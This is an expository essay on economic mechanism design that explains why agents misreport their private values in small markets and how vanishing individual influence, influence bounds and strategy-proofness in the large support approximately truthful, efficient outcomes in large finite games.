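# Vanishing influence, truthful reporting and approximate efficiency in large finite games

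## The problem of misreporting and the argument from large numbers

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies rules for reaching a joint decision when the people involved know things nobody else can check. An auctioneer has to ask bidders what a painting is worth to them, and a council has to ask households how much they would give for a new bridge. The people asked may do better by lying. A buyer may understate what she would pay, and a seller may overstate what he needs. When there are only two traders, such lies can prevent a deal that would have suited both. Economists have long expected the problem to fade as the number of traders grows, because one trader's lie then hardly moves the price and so gains him little. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, write that players without influence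 "might as well be truthful". This argument combines several steps, some much safer than others.

### The basic terms

An agent's *type* is her private information, usually how much she values each possible outcome. If Ann would sell her bicycle for any price above 48 dollars, her type is 48. A *mechanism* is a rule that turns agents' reports into an outcome, including who gets what and who pays what. In one mechanism, Ann and a buyer, Ben, each write down a value, and if Ben's is higher, he gets the bicycle at the price halfway between the two. Ann reports truthfully if she writes 48. Agents have *private values* when each agent's valuation depends only on her own type, and *interdependent values* when it also depends on what other agents know. For example, Ben's valuation may depend on whether the frame has a crack, which only Ann knows.

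A mechanism is *strategy-proof* if truthful reporting is best for every agent whatever the others report. The standard example is a sealed-bid auction for, say, a painting, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who values the painting at 100 gains nothing by bidding 70, because her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays, and she would lose the painting if the best rival bid were 80. Azevedo and Budish (2017), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, explain why designers value this property. Agents don't need to guess what others want or spend effort finding out, and those who are bad at gaming the rules are not disadvantaged. But the standard is strict, because a mechanism fails it if even one agent can gain slightly by lying at one configuration of everybody's preferences.

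*Bayes-Nash equilibrium* is a weaker requirement, under which each agent's strategy is best on average, given her beliefs about others' types and given their strategies. In a version of the painting auction where the winner pays her own bid, our bidder faces a single rival, who bids half his value. She thinks that value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and her best bid is 50. She is *shading*, which means bidding below one's value, or asking above one's cost, to move the price or pay less. Her bid is the best one *interim*, when judged against the probability distribution of the rival's bid. It is not the best one *ex post*, when judged against the 20 he actually bid, because she paid almost 30 more than she needed to. Bayes-Nash equilibrium is an interim standard, whereas strategy-proofness is an ex post one.

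An outcome is *efficient* if no other outcome would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. When people can pay each other, this means that goods go to whoever values them most. Suppose the seller values the bicycle at 48 and Ben, the buyer, values it at 52, so that efficiency calls for a sale. *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency* (Gresik and Satterthwaite, 1989) uses these two values to show how private information can prevent an efficient sale. If both values were public, a mediator could propose a price of 50 and both would accept. If the values are private, the buyer may be sure that the seller's value is between 25 and 55 and hold out for a price below 50, while the seller may be sure that the buyer's is between 45 and 75 and hold out for a price above 50. The sale then falls through, even though both are acting sensibly on what they know.

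### Why truth and efficiency conflict in small markets

Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, gives a numerical example of the incentive to misreport. A seller values an object at either 0 or 80 dollars and a buyer values it at either 20 or 100, with even odds in each case. A mediator asks for both values and, if the buyer's is higher, sets the price halfway between them. Suppose the seller's true value is 0 and she expects the buyer to be honest. If she reports 0, she sells at 10 or 50, for an average profit of 30. If she claims 80, she cannot sell to a low-value buyer but gets 90 from a high-value one, for an average of 45. A buyer who values the object at 100 has the same incentive to claim 20. If both lie, they miss a trade worth 100 dollars.

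The mediator can remove the incentive to lie by blocking some worthwhile trades. In the best plan Myerson finds that treats the two sides alike, when an eager trader meets a reluctant one, the mediator allows the sale with probability 5/6, and the eager trader then gets the whole gain of 20. Because of the random refusals, an eager trader gains nothing by pretending to be reluctant. Overall, the mediator blocks a worthwhile trade with probability 1/12.

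Some such loss is hard to avoid, and the *revelation principle* helps locate it. Take any mechanism and any equilibrium of it, even one in which agents lie. A mediator could instead ask the agents for their true types, work out what each would have reported in that equilibrium, and apply the original rule to those reports. No agent then has a reason to lie to the mediator, who already misreports for her as well as she could herself. Truthful reporting can therefore always be made a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, and the remaining question is how good an outcome it can produce.

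Leonid Hurwicz showed in 1972 that in a finite exchange economy, where people trade the goods they start with, no strategy-proof mechanism both leaves everyone at least as well off as before and always reaches an efficient allocation (Postlewaite and Schmeidler 2018, *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future*). *Incentive Compatibility* (Ledyard 2018) describes how a buyer can gain by misreporting. She works out the price she would set if she controlled the market, then reports a demand slightly below her true one so that the market clears at that price. No one can detect the lie, because someone with different tastes could have sent the same report honestly.

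Hurwicz's theorem holds for a million traders as well as for two, so large numbers can help only by making the gain from lying small, not by eliminating it. Jackson and Barbera (1995) showed that if exchange rules must be strategy-proof, so that truthful reporting is always optimal, people can trade only in a finite list of proportions fixed in advance, such as two apples for one orange. Such rules stay inefficient even in the limit as the economy grows. The literature on large economies therefore uses a weaker requirement, that reports be *epsilon-optimal*, meaning within a small amount, epsilon, of the best payoff the agent could get.

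Weakening strategy-proofness to Bayes-Nash equilibrium makes full efficiency possible with payments that balance, as Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979. But as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) points out, some agents who already know their own types would rather stay out of their mechanism, so it works only if participation is compulsory. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that full efficiency is again impossible if participation is voluntary and one seller and one buyer bargain over an indivisible object. They assume that the two values are independent, that each has positive probability density over an interval, and that the intervals overlap. The traders are risk-neutral, and no outsider puts in money. Under these conditions, no mechanism has a Bayes-Nash equilibrium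 in which the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more and each trader, knowing her own value, expects not to lose by taking part.

Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility result depends on its assumptions. They give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4, the buyer's is either 0 or 3, and a fixed price of 2 makes trade efficient. They add that spreading a little probability over the values in between is enough to make efficient trade impossible. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that an agent's utility is her value for the object plus her money, and find cases where efficient trade is possible.

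### One buyer and one seller, worked through

*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) introduced the game in which the loss is easiest to measure. The seller's value *c* and the buyer's value *v* are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller writes down an ask *a*, and the buyer writes down a bid *b*. If the bid is at least the ask, they trade at the midpoint, (*a* + *b*)/2; otherwise they don't trade.

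Honest reporting is not an equilibrium here. If the seller asks exactly *c*, a buyer with a value of 0.9 expects to gain about 0.20 by bidding honestly. If she bids 0.6 instead, she loses the trades with sellers who ask between 0.6 and 0.9 but pays less to those who ask less than 0.6, and her expected gain rises to 0.27.

The seller shades too, of course. Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium in which both offers are linear in the traders' values:

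*b* = 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and *a* = 2*c*/3 + 1/4.

(Buyers below 1/4 and sellers above 3/4 never trade, so their offers do not matter.) The buyer's formula comes from a simple balance. Given how the seller behaves, asks spread evenly over the range from 1/4 to 11/12. If the buyer raises her bid by a hair, she picks up the sellers asking just about *b* and earns *v* − *b* on each. But she also pays half of the increase to every possible seller she would have bought from anyway, those asking between 1/4 and *b*. The two effects cancel when

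*v* − *b* = (*b* − 1/4)/2,

which rearranges to the formula above. The seller's comes out of the mirror-image calculation.

Together, the two formulas imply that the bid reaches the ask only if *v* − *c* is at least 1/4, so a buyer at 0.6 and a seller at 0.4 do not trade. The gap *d* = *v* − *c* has density 1 − *d* between 0 and 1. If every worthwhile trade took place, the expected gain would be the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. Starting the integral at 1/4 gives 9/64, so the traders realise 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84%. They complete a much smaller share of the worthwhile trades. As Crawford (2015) notes in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, they trade with probability 9/32, although trade would be worthwhile half the time. Shading therefore prevents over two-fifths of the worthwhile trades, but these are the ones with the smallest gains.

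Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that with uniform values, no equilibrium of any bargaining game with voluntary participation yields more than this. Full efficiency would require an average outside subsidy of at least 1/6, which equals the average gains from trade.

Applying the 84% to other markets would be a mistake. The same auction has uncountably many other equilibria, and according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences their performance ranges from the attainable maximum to zero. Satterthwaite and Williams (1989) proved in *Bilateral trade with the sealed bid k-double auction* that for generic beliefs about values, the equilibria fall short of what the best mechanism could achieve. Crawford calls the good result for uniform values "a coincidence".

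### The argument for large populations

The buyer shades her bid only because of the term (*b* − 1/4)/2 in the condition that fixes it, which is the saving she makes by pulling the price down. If she were instead among a thousand buyers and a thousand sellers who all trade at one market-clearing price, her bid would almost never set that price. The saving would shrink towards zero, leaving *v* − *b* = 0, and she would bid her value. Gresik and Satterthwaite describe this kind of reasoning as the basis of economists' intuition that private information does less harm in bigger markets, and they measure how fast the harm shrinks. Nissim and colleagues find the same principle in research on auctions, double auctions and exchange markets.

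Spelled out, the argument has five premises.

1. Each agent's influence on the aggregate goes to zero as the number of agents grows. The *aggregate* is the distribution of all reports, or a statistic of it such as the market-clearing price. *Influence* is how far one agent's report can change the probability of an outcome.
2. A lie pays only through the aggregate. A *price-taker*, who acts as if her report could not change prices, would see no point in lying.
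3. Payoffs stay within fixed limits, so the gain from lying goes to zero.
4. Agents with a negligible gain from lying report truthfully.
5. The mechanism is efficient when reports are truthful.

If all five hold, the outcome is approximately efficient when the population is large enough. This is usually formalized by saying that the mechanism is *asymptotically efficient*, meaning that the share of possible gains lost goes to zero as the number of agents grows.

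Premises 1 to 3 together limit what an agent can gain by lying. Suppose she lies, and compare her payoff with what an honest report would have earned her at the aggregate her lie produced. By premise 2, the honest report would have left her no worse off. Moving the aggregate back to where an honest report would have put it shifts probability between outcomes by at most some small amount δ, by premise 1. By premise 3, the most she can lose on each unit of shifted probability is the difference between her best and worst payoffs. Her gain from lying is therefore at most δ times that difference. If the difference is 500 dollars and δ is one in a thousand, the lie is worth at most 50 cents to her. The size of δ depends on the mechanism and on how uncertain the other reports are.

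The argument up to this point is arithmetic, but premise 4 is a claim about behaviour. It looks shakier, because a strict maximiser would still take the 50 cents. A small gain for each agent also does not guarantee a small effect overall. Postlewaite and Schmeidler describe an exchange game in which agents report demand functions. In a large economy, these agents usually gain little by misreporting, yet the equilibrium outcome can be far from the competitive one. Some theorists avoid the premise by solving for the equilibrium directly and showing that shading shrinks towards zero as the number of agents grows. This takes more work but gives a firmer result. It also explains the word "approximately" in the conclusion, since agents who still shade a little will miss a few marginal trades.

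Each premise can fail. Premise 1 fails in knife-edge cases. Azevedo and Budish note that even in a large auction with a single market-clearing price, some sets of bids allow a single bidder to make the price jump by shading her bid. Premise 2 fails when the winners of an auction pay their own bids, since even a price-taker then wants to bid just above the price she expects. It also fails when a household's stated wish for a public good determines its own contribution, which gives it a reason to free-ride. Premise 3 fails if the stakes grow as fast as influence shrinks, because a one in *n* chance of tipping a decision worth *n* dollars to an agent is worth a dollar to her however large *n* becomes. Premise 4 can fail because a mechanism that leaves agents almost no influence makes every report nearly optimal, so truth has no advantage over other reports, an objection Nissim and colleagues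 raise to an earlier design. Premise 5 fails for the fixed-proportion trading rules that Jackson and Barbera identified, under which everyone is honest but the goods are still allocated inefficiently.

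## How much influence one agent can have

Premise 1 of the large-numbers argument, that each agent's influence goes to zero as the population grows, is false for some mechanisms. It can be false even for majority voting if everybody knows exactly how the others will vote.

Nissim and colleagues credit the formal definition of influence to two papers: Levine and Pesendorfer (1995), in *When Are Agents Negligible?*, and Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky (1996), in *Pivotal Players and the Characterization of Influence*, which reached its journal form in 2000. Suppose *n* agents each send a signal to a mechanism, which then picks an outcome. The signal can be a vote, a bid or anything else the mechanism receives from the agent. Agent *i*'s influence on an outcome is

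*V*ᵢ = the largest value of P(outcome | *i* sends *s*) − P(outcome | *i* sends *s*′),

where *s* and *s*′ range over all the signals she might send. The probabilities average over what the others might send, so influence is an interim notion. Take three people voting by majority, and let each of the other two vote yes or no with even odds. If Ann votes yes, the proposal passes unless both others vote no, which has probability 3/4. If she votes no, it passes with probability 1/4. Her influence is 1/2.

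Another measure is the probability that Ann is pivotal ex post, meaning that her vote decides the outcome given the votes the others actually cast. She is pivotal when the other two disagree, which also has probability 1/2. Häggström, Kalai and Mossel (2004) point out in *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* that the two measures agree when votes are independent and the rule is monotone, meaning that an extra yes vote can never make a proposal fail. Under such a rule, switching a vote from no to yes can move the outcome in only one direction, so no effects cancel when averaged over the others' votes. With fair-coin votes, the probability of being pivotal is the Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power.

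### Majority rule is the worst case

With an odd number *n* of voters, Ann is pivotal under majority rule when the other *n* − 1 split evenly. If each of them votes by flipping a fair coin, the probability that she is pivotal is close to √(2/(π*n*)).

| Voters | Influence of each | Sum of all influences |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 101 | 0.080 | 8.0 |
| 10,001 | 0.0080 | 80 |
| 1,000,001 | 0.00080 | 798 |

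Influence shrinks slowly as the electorate grows, halving when the number of voters quadruples. Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky proved that no mechanism can make it shrink much more slowly. Influence is greatest when the agents' signals are identically distributed and simple majority decides, so the average influence in any mechanism is at most of order 1/√*n*, provided that the signals are independent and none of the possible signals is too rare.

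For fair-coin votes, the proof takes only a few lines. Write *X*ᵢ = +1 if agent *i* votes yes and −1 if she votes no, let *S* be the sum of all the *X*ᵢ, and let *f* be the probability that the proposal passes given everybody's votes. If some agent's yes vote makes passing less likely, swap the labels on her votes. Because yes and no are equally likely, agent *i*'s influence is exactly twice the average of *X*ᵢ*f*. Adding up over all agents gives

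*V*₁ + … + *V*ₙ = 2 E[*S f*].

Since *f* must lie between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is largest when *f* is 1 whenever *S* is positive and 0 whenever *S* is negative, which is majority rule. The maximum is the average absolute value of *S*. This cannot exceed the standard deviation of *S*, which is √*n* because the *n* votes are independent, and for large *n* it is about 0.8√*n*.

The same calculation limits how many agents can have a lot of influence. If *k* agents each have influence of at least δ, we can average over everyone else's votes and apply the argument to these *k* alone. Their influences add up to at least *k*δ but no more than √*k*, so *k* is at most 1/δ². Gradwohl, Reingold and colleagues (2008) reach this bound by a similar route in *The Player's Effect*. Replacing √*k* with the exact majority figure tightens the bound to about 2/(πδ²), which doesn't depend on the size of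 the population. For δ = 0.1, at most 63 agents can have that much influence, whether they live in a town of a thousand or a country of a hundred million.

The sum of all agents' influences depends on the mechanism. Under majority rule, it grows without limit as the number of voters increases. If the mechanism instead picked one ballot at random and followed it, each of the *n* voters would have influence 1/*n*, and the sum would always be 1.

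The growing sum matters when many agents misreport in the same direction. Suppose 100 of 10,001 fair-coin voters decide to vote yes regardless. Each has an influence of only 0.008, but together they raise the chance of passage from 50% to 84%, because chance typically shifts the margin between yes and no by only about 100 votes. Groups of a fixed size do become negligible once some agents are set aside. Gradwohl and colleagues show that for any group size *m* and any threshold, one can set aside a number of agents that does not depend on *n* so that no group of up to *m* of the remaining agents has an effect above the threshold. This result does not cover a bloc that grows in proportion to √*n*.

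Fair coins are also a special case. If each of 101 voters says yes with probability 0.6, each has influence of only about 0.010 under simple majority, and with 10,001 voters the figure is below 10⁻⁹⁰. But if the proposal needs more than 60 yes votes out of 101, influence rises to 0.081. An agent has influence when the others' reports are likely to land at the point where the outcome flips. Designers tend to put that point in the likely range when they want a mechanism to be sensitive to the aggregate, as a market-clearing price is.

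Low participation also increases influence. In an example that Gradwohl and colleagues take from Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky, each agent votes with probability *p* and otherwise abstains. An agent who votes has influence of about 1/√(*pn*), up to a constant. If one agent in a hundred votes, each voter in an electorate of 10,001 has about as much influence as in a meeting of 100 people.

### Dictators, odd and even counts, and certain votes

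Suppose the mechanism follows Ann's report and ignores everyone else's. Her influence is 1 and everyone else's is 0, whatever the size of the population. The bound allows this because it limits how many agents can be influential, not which ones. Premise 1 should therefore say that influence goes to zero for all but a limited number of agents. The exception disappears if the mechanism treats all agents alike and their signals have the same distribution. Everyone then has the same influence, which must be small in a large population because only a few agents can have much.

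Another possible rule passes the proposal if the number of yes votes is even. Any voter can reverse the outcome by switching, so everyone is certain to be pivotal ex post. But if each vote is a fair coin flip, everyone's influence is zero. The number of yes votes among the others is equally likely to be odd or even, so the proposal passes with probability 1/2 whichever way Ann votes. She therefore has no reason to lie unless she learns the other votes before casting hers, in which case she can decide the outcome. A bound on influence thus gives a designer little protection against agents who spy on one another.

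The even-count rule, which is not monotone, reduces influence further than ordinary voting rules can. Kahn, Kalai and Linial proved in 1988 that if votes are independent fair coin flips and a rule is equally likely to produce either outcome, at least one voter is pivotal with probability of order log(*n*)/*n* or more. Under a monotone rule, a voter's influence equals the probability of being pivotal, so the same lower bound applies to the greatest influence.

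The bounds fail completely when nothing is uncertain. Suppose 10,001 people vote by majority, and everyone knows that 5,001 will vote yes and 5,000 no. Each yes voter could defeat the proposal by switching, so all 5,001 have an influence of 1. If each voter instead has a 1% chance of ticking the wrong box, the final margin becomes uncertain by about 20 votes either way, and each yes voter's influence falls to about 0.04.

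Gradwohl and colleagues' bound depends explicitly on the noise. If each agent has two possible signals and sends the rarer one with probability *p*, fewer than 1/(2*p*δ²) agents can have influence above δ. With *p* = 1% and δ = 0.1, that means fewer than 5,000 agents, regardless of *n*. As *p* approaches zero, the bound goes to infinity and no longer restricts how many agents can have influence above δ.

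The bounds also require some independence between agents' signals. Gradwohl and colleagues need only pairwise independence, which means that no single agent's signal carries information about any other single agent's. Becker's *On the Number of alpha-Pivotal Players* gets a stronger bound from the same assumption by splitting up the variance of the outcome. Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky's bound is tighter still, but it requires full independence, or at least independence once some outside event, such as the day's news, is known.

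When signals are not independent at all, the definition becomes misleading. Häggström and colleagues consider an electorate that always votes unanimously for one of two candidates. With three or more voters, nobody is ever pivotal under majority rule. But anyone who learns a single ballot knows who won, so the formula for *V*ᵢ gives every voter the maximum value of 1. They note that even a person whose ballot nobody counts scores highly if she always backs the favourite in the polls. In such cases the formula measures how much a vote reveals about the outcome, not how much it changes the outcome. Whether an agent gains by lying depends on how the outcome changes when she alters her report while her type, and with it her beliefs about the others, stays the same. In the unanimous electorate that change is zero. When signals are independent, the two measures agree.

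Differential privacy, a concept from computer science, is similar to these definitions but stricter. It limits the effect of one agent's input for every possible set of the others' inputs, not just on average.

### Why a finite crowd can differ from a continuum

Economists often avoid these calculations by assuming a *continuum* of agents, an infinite population in which each agent has zero weight, like a single point on a line, and so cannot affect the aggregate. Levine and Pesendorfer describe a simple class of dynamic games in which a finite population, however large, can behave radically differently from a continuum.

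Corporate takeovers are one of their examples, and invented numbers can show where the difference comes from. Suppose a firm has a million shareholders with one share each. A share is worth $10 under the present management and would be worth $20 under a raider, who offers $12 a share on condition that at least half the shareholders accept. With a continuum of shareholders, the bid cannot succeed. A shareholder who expects it to succeed would keep her share, which would then be worth $20, because her refusal doesn't affect the outcome. Every other shareholder reasons the same way.

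With a million shareholders there is another equilibrium, in which exactly 500,000 accept. If one of them refused, the bid would fail and she would have a share worth $10 instead of $12 in cash. Those who do not accept do even better, ending up with $20. The raider gets the firm at a low price because every seller is certain that the deal depends on her. The same would be true with a billion shareholders.

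The equilibrium no longer holds if the post loses 1% of acceptances at random. The chance that any one letter is decisive is then at most about 0.6%. A shareholder gains $2 by accepting if her letter is decisive, but loses $8 if the bid would have succeeded without it. She therefore accepts only if the chance that her letter is decisive is at least four times the chance that the bid would succeed without it. As a result, the bid has less than a 1% chance of success in any equilibrium, which is almost what the continuum model predicts.

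But a very small amount of noise would not be enough. If the post lost only one letter in a million, the probability that all 500,000 acceptances arrived would be 0.61. Each seller would still be decisive most of the time, and the raider's equilibrium would survive. Levine and Pesendorfer's theorem therefore assumes that the aggregate level of noise does not vanish too quickly as the number of players grows. Under that assumption, the discrepancy disappears. Their other examples have the same structure. If a monopolist selling a durable good could exactly observe a single customer holding out for a lower price, she could respond to that customer. A government deciding whether to keep its policy promises could likewise respond to one citizen.

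Repeated games raise the same problem, since players can reward or punish one another for earlier actions. In a continuum nobody can detect an individual who deviates, while in a finite population a deviation "may be small, but it is perfectly observable" (*An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, 2014). A million players could in principle sustain elaborate cooperation by agreeing that a single defection ends it for everyone.

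Around 1980, Edward Green worked out what this means for markets. In an account of collusion that Green attributes to George Stigler, firms can keep prices high if each fears that cheating would set off a price war. This seems to contradict Cournot's older view that large markets are competitive. In *Noncooperative Price Taking in Large Dynamic Markets*, Green (1982) enlarges a market by adding exact copies of it, so that the ratio of firms to consumers and the competitive prices stay the same. One firm's extra output then becomes a smaller share of the total. If one of ten equal firms cheats by raising its output by a fifth, total supply grows by 2%. With a thousand firms, it grows by only 0.02%, which ordinary fluctuations in demand would easily hide. Green concludes that firms in a large market are not visible enough to sustain collusion unless information is extraordinarily precise.

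Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky's *Large Non-Anonymous Repeated Games* (2001) derives this result, and Hamid Sabourian's extension of it, from the limit on the number of influential agents. Players can respond only to what they observe, and only a limited number of players can have much influence on that in any period. The rest therefore have little to gain from doing anything other than maximizing their payoff in that period. Green's and Sabourian's versions required that the observed outcome not depend on which player took which action, but this argument does not.

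The amount of noise needed depends on how much the players can observe. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, measure this by channel capacity, the maximum amount of information about players' actions that the observed signals can carry. When noise affects each player independently, cooperation is impossible if the capacity per player is much smaller than the discount rate, the rate at which players mark down future payoffs. They also prove a near converse, that enough capacity per player makes cooperation possible under a condition that lets players tell different deviations apart. The information per player goes to zero as the group grows if everybody sees only one market price, recorded to a fixed number of digits. It need not fall if everybody instead sees a slightly unreliable record of each person's conduct. Agents in a large group then need not be negligible,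 and the group may cooperate as well as a small one.

### Using continuum strategies in a finite game

Recent theorems are more favourable to the continuum model for a mechanism that collects reports only once than for a repeated game. They concern games in which a player's payoff depends on her own action and on the distribution of everyone's actions, and varies continuously with that distribution. Chen, Wu and Xu (2020) prove in *A Unifying Closed Graph Property for Equilibria in Large Games* that if a sequence of ever larger finite games converges to a continuum game, and the action distributions in their equilibria also converge, then the limit of those distributions is an equilibrium distribution of the continuum game. The theorem does not cover the takeover bid, because a shareholder's payoff jumps when acceptances reach one half.

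That result goes from finite games to the continuum. In practice one more often wants to go the other way, solving the continuum game because it is easier and then having real players use the solution. Chen, Wu and Xu (2025), in *The equilibrium properties of direct strategy profiles in games with many players*, ask whether those players would have any reason to deviate from it. In their example, *n* drivers choose between a wide road and a narrow one. If a fraction *x* of the drivers take a road, the journey takes *x* hours on the wide road and 2*x* hours on the narrow one. In the continuum, one third of the drivers take the narrow road, and everybody travels for 40 minutes. But each driver is indifferent between the roads, so this split doesn't determine which road a particular driver takes. The solution is for every driver to pick the narrow road with probability 1/3.

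With finitely many drivers this is not quite an equilibrium, because a driver adds to the congestion on the road she picks, and adds more on the narrow one. Her expected journey takes (2*n* + 4)/(3*n*) hours by the narrow road and (2*n* + 1)/(3*n*) by the wide one. She saves 1/(3*n*) of an hour by always taking the wide road instead of randomising. With 100 drivers that is 12 seconds, and with 10,000 it is about a tenth of a second.

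These are expected savings, before anyone knows how the random choices turn out. Afterwards one road will usually be more crowded than it should be, and some drivers will regret their choice. Chen and colleagues prove that this regret also becomes negligible, with probability approaching one. It shrinks more slowly than the expected saving, which falls like 1/*n*. The typical difference between the two journey times falls like 1/√*n*, from about 8.5 minutes with 100 drivers to about 50 seconds with 10,000.

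An earlier theorem by Ehud Kalai covers players with private information. Gossner, Kalai and Weber (2009) summarise it as showing that, in games where many players with independent types move once and simultaneously, equilibria are robust to changes in the structure of the game, such as letting players see something of what others have done and then revise their own choice. Kalai also assumes that payoffs vary continuously with the aggregate. The even-count vote shows why he needs this assumption, because a single ballot reverses the outcome while hardly changing the share of yes votes, and anyone who saw the other ballots would want to revise hers.

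Chen and colleagues' theorems also require a continuity condition on how strategies vary from player to player. A contrived version of the road example shows what can go wrong without it. In this version, each driver has a cost per hour of delay, *c*, and these costs are spread evenly between 1 and 2. Every driver is still indifferent between the roads at the continuum equilibrium, so any assignment that puts a third of the traffic on the narrow road is also an equilibrium. Under one such assignment, every driver whose *c* is a rational number (a ratio of whole numbers) takes the narrow road, and all the others randomise. This is harmless in the continuum, because rational numbers make up a zero share of the numbers between 1 and 2. But in a finite population where every driver's *c* happens to be rational, everybody takes the narrow road, however many drivers there are. The continuity condition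 excludes assignments like this one, in which players with almost identical preferences behave quite differently. It holds automatically when there are only finitely many kinds of payoff.

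## Changing the aggregate and changing one's own outcome

Premise 2 of the large-numbers argument is that an agent can gain from lying only by changing the aggregate. Whether this is true depends on the mechanism, not on the number of agents. An agent's report shifts the aggregate slightly and also determines what she gets at any given aggregate, and only the first effect shrinks as the population grows.

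A school lottery shows the difference. Schools A and B have 100 places each, and 600 families apply, of whom 400 prefer A and 200 prefer B. Each school draws lots among the families who rank it first, and considers second choices only if it has places left. Ann, one of the 400, values a place at A at 1, a place at B at 0.8 and no place at 0. If everyone is honest, she has a 1/4 chance at A, which is worth 0.25 to her. If she ranks B first instead, she competes with 200 others for 100 places, and her expected payoff is 0.8 × 100/201, or 0.398. Lying gains her 0.148, and it would gain her 0.150 in a district a thousand times larger.

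This procedure is the *Boston mechanism*, which many cities have used to assign school places. The proportions come from Azevedo and Budish's (2017) *Supplementary Appendix to "Strategy-proofness in the Large"*.

### Splitting the gain from a lie

Azevedo and Budish write the gain from a lie as a sum of two parts. They consider *anonymous* mechanisms, under which an agent's outcome depends only on her own report and on the distribution of all reports, μ̂. Take an agent of type *t* who is thinking of reporting *t*′. Let *u*(*t*′, μ̂) be her payoff from the outcome that the mechanism gives to someone who reports *t*′ when the distribution is μ̂. Let P(μ̂ | *t*′) be the probability of that distribution if she reports *t*′. Her expected gain from lying is

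Σ P(μ̂ | *t*) [*u*(*t*′, μ̂) − *u*(*t*, μ̂)] + Σ [P(μ̂ | *t*′) − P(μ̂ | *t*)] *u*(*t*′, μ̂),

where both sums run over all possible distributions.

The first sum is *envy*, the amount by which she prefers the outcomes of agents who report *t*′ when the aggregate is unchanged. The second is what she gains by moving the aggregate. Ann's envy is 0.8 × 100/200 − 0.25 = 0.15, and she loses 0.002 by moving the aggregate, because her application lowers the odds at B. In the larger district this loss falls to 0.000002, while her envy stays at 0.15. Premise 2 amounts to requiring that envy never be positive.

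### A standard for large markets

Azevedo and Budish, whose paper appeared in a journal in 2019, turned this idea into a standard that they call *strategy-proofness in the large*. Scale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and let *U*ₙ(*t*, *t*′, *m*) be the expected payoff of an agent of type *t* who reports *t*′ when the other *n* − 1 reports are independent draws from a distribution *m*. A mechanism meets the standard if, for every *m* that gives each type a positive probability and every ε > 0, there is a market size *n*₀ such that

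*U*ₙ(*t*, *t*, *m*) ≥ *U*ₙ(*t*, *t*′, *m*) − ε

for all *n* ≥ *n*₀ and all types *t* and *t*′. Azevedo and Budish call a mechanism that fails *manipulable in the large*.

The standard lies between two older ones, which differ from it in the reports against which honesty must be nearly optimal.

| Standard | In a large market, honesty must be nearly optimal against |
|---|---|
| Ex post approximate strategy-proofness | every possible list of the others' reports |
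| Strategy-proofness in the large | every distribution *m* with full support (each type has positive probability), with independent draws |
| Approximate Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility | the one distribution that the agents believe in |

The uniform-price auction, in which all winners pay one market-clearing price, meets the middle standard. It fails the ex post standard because in knife-edge cases a single bid makes the price jump.

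The school lottery can satisfy the weakest standard and still fail the middle one. If all the families believe that half of them prefer each school, everyone expects a 1/3 chance at whichever school she ranks first. Ann then gets 0.33 from honesty and 0.27 from lying, so honesty is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. It is no longer an equilibrium if the families believe that two-thirds prefer A. A designer who relies on Bayes-Nash incentives therefore has to know what the families believe, and the families have to share the same beliefs. Strategy-proofness in the large requires neither, because in a large enough market an agent would gain too little by lying to justify the effort of studying the others' preferences.

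### Why a mechanism without envy leaves little to gain

A mechanism is *envy-free* if, according to the types agents report, no agent prefers another agent's outcome to her own. For example, a market is envy-free if everyone faces the same prices and has the same budget, since each agent could have bought whatever anyone else bought. Azevedo and Budish prove that every envy-free anonymous mechanism is strategy-proof in the large.

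Most of the proof follows from the two sums. Envy-freeness means that the first sum is not positive, except when nobody in the population has the type that the agent imitates, and the probability of that falls exponentially with *n*. For the second sum, they compare how likely a given distribution is under the two reports:

P(μ̂ | *t*′) / P(μ̂ | *t*) = [μ̂(*t*′)/*m*(*t*′)] / [μ̂(*t*)/*m*(*t*)].

Here μ̂(*t*) is the share of agents who report *t*, and *m*(*t*) is the expected share. By the law of large numbers, actual shares usually lie within about 1/√*n* of expected ones, so the ratio is usually within about 1/√*n* of 1. Larger deviations are too rare to matter. Since payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the second sum is at most of order *n*^(−1/2). (Strictly, the theorem gives *n*^(−1/2+ε) for any ε > 0.)

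Averaging the ratio also gives the constant. If the two types have probabilities *p* and *q*, the most that an agent can gain by moving the aggregate is about

0.4 √((1/*p* + 1/*q*)/*n*).

With 10,000 agents and two equally likely types, this limit is 0.008. A voter in an electorate of that size has the same influence under majority rule, because majority rule is the worst case. If each of the two types has a probability of 1%, the limit rises to about 0.056.

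Some mechanisms create envy only when they break ties. Under *random serial dictatorship*, agents draw lottery numbers and, in that order, pick their favourite remaining object. An agent may envy those with better numbers but never those with worse ones. Azevedo and Budish show that every mechanism with this property is also strategy-proof in the large, though their bound on the gain from misreporting shrinks more slowly, like *n*^(−1/4).

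The slower rate comes from comparing what two types get on average. If the lottery numbers are divided into *K* equal bands, from worst to best, an agent in one band likes her outcome at least as much as that of anyone in the band below. If both types are spread evenly over the bands, this comparison covers everyone except those in the top band, and average envy is at most about 1/*K*. The spread is never perfectly even, however, and to keep the total error over *K* bands below 1/*K*, each band's share must be accurate to about 1/*K*². Random draws are accurate to about 1/√*n*, so *K* can be at most about *n*^(1/4).

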